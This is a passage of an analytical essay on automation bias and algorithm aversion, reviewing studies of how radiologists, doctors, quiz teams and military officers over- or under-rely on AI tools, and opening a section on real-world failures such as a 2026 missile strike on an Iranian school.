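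If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override, the best threshold for the 1% tool drops to about 2.1 and the catch rate rises to 44%. A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch rare errors therefore has to accept more needless overrides, and tell the radiologists that it accepts them. If it criticises every needless override, it will push the threshold back up.

### The tool's answer becomes the starting point

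People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Virginia Eubanks describes something similar in *Automating Inequality*, where caseworkers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were tempted to change their own estimates of risk to match the software's score.

Radiologists can follow a tool's wrong suggestions when reading images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

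| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, but the most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the novices to get the rating right when it was wrong. An organisation that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would see little reason to assign its most experienced staff to the work.

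The size of the drop is weaker evidence about ordinary practice. The experiment didn't use a real product, and a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long. The higher figures also come from images with correct suggestions, which may have helped radiologists, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of that help rather than harm from wrong suggestions. The experiment also doesn't distinguish anchoring from deference. A radiologist might have started from the suggested rating and adjusted too little, or might have assumed the system had detected something they couldn't see. Having radiologists rate each image before seeing the suggestion would help to tell the two apart.

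### Trained doctors and a chatbot's errors

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of language models would still follow one when it was wrong. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

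Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor could identify. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

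Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the harm done by wrong advice, because three of the second group's six vignettes had correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses comes from the other three, where the gap would be about 29 points. The second group would then have been right in about 62% of those cases instead of 90.5%. Some of these doctors never saw the errors, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according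 to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done worse without their 20 hours of training. It also had no group working without AI, unlike an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. The 14 points are therefore the difference between getting good advice and getting partly bad advice, and a hospital can't use them to judge whether its doctors would be better off without the tool.

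Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information from a colleague would also mislead a doctor. The scores might have fallen just as far if a senior consultant had suggested the same wrong diagnoses. In that case, the trial measured how people respond to bad advice in general. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* gives this some support. It describes research in which doctors accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected wrong ones, whichever kind came first.

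To settle the matter, researchers would need two more groups, who receive exactly the same recommendations under a colleague's name, with and without the errors. What counts is then a difference between differences:

$$(\text{score with correct AI advice} - \text{score with flawed AI advice}) - (\text{score with a colleague's correct advice} - \text{score with a colleague's flawed advice}).$$

If this difference is about zero, the doctors are no more vulnerable to the machine than to a colleague. If it is clearly positive, something about the machine makes its errors more persuasive. Suppose a colleague's errors do half as much damage as the machine's, so that the true difference is seven points. A trial with the same precision per doctor would need roughly 240 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than five times as many as Qazi and colleagues had. That may be why researchers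 have been slow to include the extra groups. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger trial by the same team, tested warning signals on 72 doctors instead.

Even if the objection is right, it should reassure a hospital only a little, because a colleague advises a few doctors and can explain what they saw, while the same software may advise every doctor in the building. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If the problem is bad advice in general, doctors need practice in challenging any suggestion, and lessons on how language models work will help little.

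*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, found no sign of doctors copying a chatbot. Some specialists received the chatbot's assessment of the patient before the visit, and others did not. A classifier trained to tell the two groups' notes apart did hardly better than chance, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot was usually right and the doctors would have reached the same view anyway, their notes would look alike whether or not they had thought for themselves. The comparison would also miss a handful of wrong assessments that doctors adopted. Clinicians do accept some wrong assessments from software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious diseases, cites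 a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that people who reason with a chatbot can go beyond automation bias into "cognitive surrender", in which they adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and let it replace their own judgement. Shaw and Nave contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result.

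In three experiments, a total of 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The obvious answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT within the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation.

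Participants opened the chat for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

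The 79.8% overstates the harm the chatbot did, because many of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Its wrong answer was the one such puzzles are designed to elicit, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a loss of 14.3 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. People opened the chat for only about half the puzzles, so if the unopened chat had no effect, the loss where they did open it was probably nearer 27 points.

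The 25.2-point gain from correct answers was larger than that loss. With the chatbot right half the time, participants would average about 51%, compared with 46% alone. If they behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have needed to be right in only 36% of cases for them to do as well as they did alone. So people can surrender, in Shaw and Nave's sense, and still do better than they would alone. Shaw and Nave accept this, and say that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy.

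It is also doubtful that the experiments measured surrender as defined, because the data show whether participants followed the chatbot's advice but not whether they scrutinised it. Shaw and Nave counted participants as surrendering when they consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong surrendered in 73.2% of cases, rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still failed in 7.1%. The 73.2% would include anyone who worked hard on the puzzle, fell into the trap and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer.

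Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* overstates the evidence when it reports that users rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The participants were more confident with the chatbot than without it, which suggests that most did not realise when it was wrong.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the pooled data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also less likely to follow them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result. Across its experiments, of all the traits on a scale of susceptibility to persuasion, a low inclination to effortful thinking had the clearest link with being persuaded.

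Rewards and feedback reduced overreliance. In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and also followed correct advice slightly more often. So they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time, and courts and many other workplaces lack such instant feedback.

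### Does fluent text pass for competence?

Many researchers suspect that language models are harder to resist than older tools because they write well. Readers have learned to take clumsy, hesitant prose as a sign that the writer is unsure, but a model can write smoothly even when it is wrong, such as when it describes a disease the patient does not have. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a human name or a conversational style may lead users to give a system's statements more authority than its abilities justify.

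It is reasonable to suspect that human-like cues lead people to surrender their judgement to a tool, but experiments have hardly tested this so far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Shaw and Nave did not examine whether such cues cause surrender, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test in the clinical studies it reviewed. The mammogram experiment gives a reason for caution, because its suggestions misled most of the radiologists even though they were only categories, with no prose.

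Having any answer on the screen may influence people more than how it is written. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who saw AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The study does not establish why. They may have trusted the AI, a ready answer may have made it seem easy to commit themselves, or the fluent wording may have suppressed doubts that would have made them pause. The study also used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so it is unclear whether a mostly correct AI has the same effect. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same right and wrong answers in polished prose and as bare phrases, then test whether people reject the wrong answers less often when they are polished.

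In a high-stakes organisation, "I don't know" is often the most useful thing a person can say, because it leads them to look for more evidence. A doctor orders another test, and an intelligence analyst asks for another source.

### Time is short

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with 30 seconds followed it 72.3% of the time and the others 74.6%, so the time limit made almost no difference. This result favours the view that time pressure leaves people suspicious but unable to act on their suspicion, rather than the view that it makes them more gullible.

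Time pressure made people who rejected a wrong answer less likely to find the right one. In the pooled data from all three experiments, the share who rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points under time pressure, to 6.2%. The share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 percentage points, to 13.8%. Telling hurried staff to be more sceptical would not have helped them much, because they needed time to work out the right answer.

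The demand for speed in armed forces grows during a war. A former senior US military official told Defense One that about two weeks into a conflict, planners have worked through their list of targets and commanders demand new ones quickly. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affect them.

### Responsibility feels shared

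A person who works with a tool may feel that the decision is only partly theirs. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague told some students they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students checked the automation more and made fewer errors than students without this responsibility. But in another of the group's experiments, crews of two made about as many automation errors as people working alone, and Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that the bias affects teams.

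Two people checking a tool's output can easily miss as many errors as one, because each may relax when the other is there. If one attentive person notices half of the errors, two such people working independently would miss only a quarter. But if each relaxes and notices only 30%, together they would miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7), about as many as one attentive person alone.

Fear of blame can also push people towards the tool. A judge who releases a defendant against a high risk score will have to explain that decision if the defendant commits a crime, whereas one who follows the score can point to it. To protect themselves, people in this position may follow an output they privately doubt, so better calibrated trust would not change what they do. The same experiments suggest that accountability reduces overreliance when people answer for how good the decision was. If they answer only for departing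 from the tool, accountability will increase overreliance.

### Skill loss

These mechanisms all act at the moment of decision, but over months, reliance may also weaken the skill people need to notice errors. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that an operator who mostly monitors a machine gradually becomes an inexperienced one.

The best-known evidence from medicine is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which Shaw and Nave cite as a sign that reliance erodes expertise. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and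 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

One would expect this drop if doctors had come to depend on the highlighting. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres that never used AI, so anything else that changed over those months could also explain the drop. Workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, including those done with AI, and hurried doctors find less. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than the same centres had found before AI was introduced. Lost skill alone would not obviously explain that, since the doctors had the tool's help in those cases, but a busier department or a different mix of patients might.

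Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, especially for experienced doctors. They may have kept the ability to spot adenomas but searched less actively. If so, a reminder might quickly restore their detection rate, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A convincing replication would randomly assign some centres to adopt the tool and others to wait, then measure unaided detection in both groups for a year or more, with similar patients and workloads. It would also need to follow doctors after the tool is removed to see how quickly they recover.

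### Is a tool most dangerous when it is most reliable?

Reliability contributes to several of these mechanisms, since people watch a reliable tool less, see fewer of its errors and practise less without it. Some philosophers and human factors researchers conclude that AI can be most dangerous when it is highly reliable but still imperfect. In their view, staff stay alert when they monitor a plainly unreliable tool, and the danger disappears when a tool hardly ever fails, like a car's automatic gearbox.

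A better tool can do more harm if its users' vigilance falls fast enough relative to its error rate. If the tool errs in a share *e* of cases and users catch a share *c* of the errors, they miss 100 × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors in every 100 cases. The catch rates below are made up to show how far vigilance would have to fall for a better tool to do more harm.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors per 100 cases | Share caught | Errors that slip through |
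|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 95% | 5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 97% | 3 | 0% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |

In 100 cases, the 90% accurate tool makes ten errors, of which users catch six and miss four. The 99% accurate tool makes only one error per 100 cases on average, and users catch just a fifth of its errors, so they miss 0.8 per 100 cases. Users are much less vigilant with the more accurate tool, yet a fifth as many errors reach patients. Even if users caught none of its errors, they would miss only one per 100 cases, compared with four for the less accurate tool.

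A modest improvement in accuracy can still let more errors through if reviewers become less vigilant. Going from 90% to 95% has this effect if reviewers then catch less than 20% of the errors, as in the second row. Once the tool makes fewer than four errors in 100 cases, fewer get through than before even if reviewers catch none, because four used to get through. So a small upgrade that leads everyone to stop checking may be riskier than a large one. The ideal reviewer described earlier catches 46% of errors at a 10% error rate and 10% at a 1% rate, so the better tool also reduces the errors that get through, from 5.4 to 0.9 per 100 cases.

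The 99% tool would do more harm than the 90% one only if the organisation used it on more than five times as many cases, if each missed error did more than five times as much harm, or if the two increases multiplied to more than five, such as three times the cases and twice the harm per error.

A fivefold increase in volume is plausible, because people use a good tool more. But it counts against the tool only if the extra decisions would not otherwise have been made. Suppose a hospital used the 90% tool on 1,000 scans and now uses the 99% tool on 5,000. Forty errors go undetected in each period. If doctors previously read the other 4,000 scans alone and got 5% wrong, errors on those scans have fallen from 200 to 32, and patients as a group are much better off. But if an air force uses a faster tool to strike five times as many targets, the extra strikes replace no human decisions, so the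 deaths caused by errors in those strikes would not otherwise have occurred.

Errors could also become more severe. Those left in a very good tool may be concentrated in unusual cases, where a wrong answer does the most damage and the user has the least experience. Staff who no longer check the tool may also repeat an error for months before anybody notices. Those who have lost the skill to work without it will cope badly when it fails altogether. High reliability alone does not imply a fivefold increase, or anything close to it. An organisation worried about this would have to examine which errors remain, how long they go unnoticed and whether its staff can still do the work without the tool.

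## Why do people ignore a tool that would help them?

A correct output helps only if someone acts on it. A nurse who has silenced an alarm can miss a patient who needs help, and a doctor can keep a wrong diagnosis while the right one is on her screen. Some of this underreliance comes from how people react to a machine's errors. But users also reject correct outputs for good reasons, because even an unreliable tool is sometimes right.

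### Giving up on a tool after seeing it err

People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this tendency in five studies with about 2,400 participants.

In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some made 15 forecasts and saw their own results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five points of the student's actual rank.

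The model missed by about 23 points on average and participants by about 27, but people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. In one of the four studies that compared groups, the drop among people who had seen the model do better could have been due to chance, but the drop appeared again in a replication with more than twice as many participants. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

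Participants had some reason to be disappointed in the model. The researchers had introduced it as sophisticated, yet fewer than one in five of its forecasts were accurate enough to earn the dollar. But participants' own forecasts earned it even less often, so the model was still the better choice. Choosing their own forecasts cost participants about 40 cents on average, or 22% of what the model would have earned them. In two of the other studies, where participants forecast air travel from US states, the model's errors were half the size of theirs, and choosing their own forecasts cost them about 40% of the bonus. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

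### A small amount of control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten points and 73% when they could overrule ten of its 20 forecasts.

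The amount of control people had over the model hardly affected whether they chose it. In a second study, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten points, 71% when the limit was five points and 68% when it was two, compared with 47% when they could not adjust them at all. Participants with the two-point limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. Their accuracy improved because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who had been free to adjust the forecasts were also more willing to use an algorithm again after learning how they had done.

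This remedy suits forecasts on a scale better than the yes-or-no outputs common in hospitals and courts. A planner can trim a supply estimate by 2%, but a judge deciding whether to detain someone has no small adjustment to make. Token control over the output would presumably also make people more willing to use a bad model, and these experiments tested only a model that outperformed the participants. An organisation should therefore know that its tool outperforms the sceptics before offering them this control to win them over.

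### Why other experiments found the opposite

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay participants followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for numerical estimates about an image and for forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom.

The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also chose the model if they hadn't seen how it performed, and aversion appeared after they saw it err. People's choices also depended on whose judgement the alternative was. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants similarly seemed more willing to bet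 on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although this compares separate studies.

Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. An experienced radiologist who has seen a tool fail and has her own opinion meets all three conditions for aversion, so a survey of the public about AI is a poor guide to how she will behave.

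The task also matters. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not need personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people are averse to AI if either condition is missing. Patients and defendants usually want to be treated as individuals, so they would be harder to win over than someone forecasting sales.

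Average aversion to AI is small, at least among consumers. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) puts it at 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person offered the human option would respond more favourably than a random person offered the AI about 56% of the time (50% would mean no difference). Both meta-analyses measure what people prefer, not whether they reject the outputs they should.

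### When doubt is well founded

In the forecasting experiments, rejecting the model counts as a mistake because the model was better by design and the participants had no information that it lacked, but neither condition is guaranteed in a real workplace.

A tool may have performed well on people unlike those it is now used on. Suppose a vendor tests an infection alarm in an intensive care unit where 20% of patients have the infection. The alarm catches 90% of infections and goes off wrongly for 5% of the other patients. In 1,000 patients, that makes 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of alarms are correct. On a general ward where 2% of patients have the infection, the same alarm produces 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% are correct. A ward nurse is therefore right to trust an alarm far less than the vendor's figures suggest. Her patients may also differ in ways that change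 the 90% and 5% rates.

A high false-alarm rate is a reason to doubt any single alarm, but is not enough by itself to justify ignoring them all. If a check takes ten minutes, she spends about 37 minutes checking for each infection she finds, which may be an excellent use of her time.

Some outputs are hard to check. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their final judgements. They had worked out ways to relate the tool's findings to their own, which took time and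 effort. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools had little influence on their decisions.

A trained radiologist with a queue of scans waiting has little basis for changing her mind when a tool gives a different answer without explaining it, so the difference should not be put down to some radiologists being open-minded and others stubborn. The study did not measure whether the departments that set the results aside made more errors, so it can't show how much of this was underreliance.

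### Information the tool does not have

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of private information in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to override the formula, however accurate it has been. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient never took the drug listed in his record.

How telling must such information be? For a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding a tool helps only if the tool is more likely to be wrong than right in the case at hand. If the tool's accuracy is *p*, this requires

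$$\frac{P(\text{information} \mid \text{tool wrong})}{P(\text{information} \mid \text{tool right})} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

To justify overriding a tool that is right 90% of the time, a piece of information must be more than nine times as common in cases the tool gets wrong as in cases it gets right. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the information must be more than 99 times as common. A broken leg easily passes this test, but a feeling that the defendant seemed sincere probably does not.

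*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested how well professionals combine their own knowledge with a tool's predictions. Radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

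According to the experiment, this happened because the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the predictions as independent evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same image. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI contributes new evidence that should multiply those odds by six. The odds should become 6 to 4, a chance of 60%. If she gives the evidence half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, she reaches only 38%. But if the AI was reacting to a shadow she had already taken into account, she should have stayed near 20%, so 38% is too high.

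Partial adjustment is therefore too cautious in one situation and too trusting in the other. Telling people to "trust the AI more" would correct the first mistake but worsen the second. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it would usually be better for either the AI or a radiologist to read a case alone than for a radiologist to read it with AI help.

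### Doctors with a language model

The best-known trial of doctors with a language model found little benefit. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and 74% for those who had only conventional resources. This difference could easily be chance (95% interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

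*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared, so the result does not show that the doctors ignored good advice. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or stuck to their first idea. They may also have written poor prompts, in which case some never saw the correct answer. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a hospital would have to read the doctors' chats to find out which it had.

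A second trial, published later, found a clear benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* asked 92 doctors what to do next for patients in five written cases, where there was often no single right answer. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. Both trials used GPT-4 and the second began a day after the first, so better technology can't explain the different results. Even if the two scoring systems are comparable, chance could explain the difference between the first trial's gain of 2 points and the second's 6.5.

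The form of the advice may matter more than access to it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, doctors who saw a model's standard output did not do significantly better than doctors without advice (a gain of 5.0 points, 95% interval −1.8 to 11.8). Neither did those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Advice with step-by-step reasoning helped the most. One explanation may be that doctors reject some correct answers because they can't see what supports them, though persuasive reasoning could also lead them to accept wrong answers.

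Some doctors deliberately protect their own judgement. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically worked out their own diagnosis first and then used a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Diagnosing first guards against anchoring on a wrong suggestion, but a doctor who literally refused to be persuaded would also keep a wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

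### Sure and wrong

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses a quiz tournament to look more closely at when people turn down correct help. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI systems as teammates. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw the two systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time, while a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time.

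The teams failed to use correct AI answers more often than they switched to wrong ones. When their first answer was wrong and at least one AI had the right one, they did not adopt it in 3.9% of cases. When their first answer was right, they gave it up for a wrong AI answer in 1.7%.

These two rates are not quite comparable, because the 1.7% includes cases where an AI agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to abandon it. The order reverses when neither AI agreed with the team. Teams gave up a right answer in 12.9% of those cases and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 2.0%. The 12.9% is based on few cases, but it comes closer to what relative self-reliance measures. The headline figures are therefore weak evidence that underreliance is the bigger problem.

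The study is more informative about when underreliance occurs. Teams missed correct help 16.9% of the time when they were confident in their wrong answer and 1.1% of the time when they were unsure of it. When one AI shared the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, though there were few such cases. A hospital that buys a second tool as a safeguard could have the same problem, because a doctor may cite whichever tool agrees with her.

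Players had good reason to ignore the AI systems' confidence scores. When humans and AI disagreed, picking the answer with the highest confidence score did barely better than chance.

Skill at the quiz did not predict skill at using the AI. Some strong teams too often rejected the AI's help when it was correct, and some weak teams too often accepted it when it was wrong. Middling teams balanced these two errors best. However, a separate comparison in the same study found that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill ones, and nine teams are too few to settle the question. It would still be unwise to assume that a department's best diagnostician will also be the best at working with its software.

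In another part of the game, the AI systems could answer on their own, and teams could silence one that was losing them points. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to silence it. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing systems than they would have by leaving them on. Dropping a tool after a bad error can look just like algorithm aversion and still be the right decision, so an observer can't judge it from the reaction alone.

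### What officers want before they trust a system

Military officers' doubts seem to depend on what an AI system does and who controls it. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 (*Trust but verify*, 2024). Each officer read nine versions of a fictional war in which the army used a new AI system. The versions varied at random in nine respects, such as the system's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed.

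*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports officers' average trust in AI systems on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust was 0.59 for the least precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control, 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous, and 0.47 when the most civilians died. Officers also trusted systems more when they had non-lethal purposes or were regulated. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

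Most of this doubt is conditional, and better systems and closer oversight could reduce it. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strikes where no human could be held accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." If both meant what they said, test results would sway only the first officer.

In a follow-up survey, nearly 500 cadets trusted AI systems more than the senior officers did and accepted less accurate ones, particularly when the system contributed most to the mission. A unit could therefore have a commander who overrides a targeting tool too often and lieutenants who follow it too readily, and they would need different training.

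The survey scenarios described outcomes as well as technology, so an officer who "distrusts" a system that kills 1,000 civilians may expect it to work as designed but object to using it. A better demonstration would not remove that objection. The officers also did not use any system, so their answers don't establish which outputs they would reject.

### Does adding a human reviewer improve the result?

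Adding a human reviewer to an AI tool can make results worse, although organisations often assume that two judgements are better than one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better when people created content with AI.

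The result also depended on whether humans or the AI performed better alone. When humans did, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI did, the combination tended to do worse than the AI. One plausible reason is that people who are better at the task are also better at spotting the AI's errors, while people who are worse at it often replace correct outputs with wrong answers.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested older systems. As AI improves, it will outperform people working alone on more tasks, and adding a human reviewer may then reduce accuracy more often. An organisation may still want a person to answer for the decision, or to catch a rare but disastrous error. But it cannot assume that a reviewer makes decisions more accurate, and should compare the person and tool together with each of them alone.

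### The errors that nobody reports

When people underrely on a tool, they lose the benefit of its correct output. Suppose doctors at a hospital miss 200 fractures a year when they read X-rays alone, and a new tool marks 150 of these. If the doctors dismiss one in three of those correct marks, they find 100 of the 200 fractures and still miss 100, including 50 that the tool had marked.

The hospital's annual figures will show that missed fractures fell by half, and everyone will call the tool a success. Nobody will file a report about the 50 that were still missed, because each looks like an ordinary missed fracture. The doctor who dismissed the mark usually doesn't learn that it was right. If she does, reporting it would mean volunteering her own mistake. By contrast, when a doctor follows a wrong output, the hospital has a new kind of error that it can attribute to a specific product and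 raise with the vendor.

Often there is no record to search. Some systems don't keep the outputs that users override, and a doctor who never opens the tool leaves no output to compare with the outcome. A hospital that kept every output and matched it with later diagnoses could count its 50 patients. A court can't do the same for defendants whom a judge detained despite a low risk score, because it can't observe what they would have done if released.

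## What has it cost to discover a tool's limits through failure?

When people follow a wrong output and somebody dies or goes to prison, investigators may spend years working out what happened. Their reports describe real users under real pressure, which experiments with puzzles and written cases cannot. The harm in the five cases below ranged from a $5,000 fine to more than 150 deaths, and most of it fell on people who had never used the tool.

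### A school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on anonymous officials.

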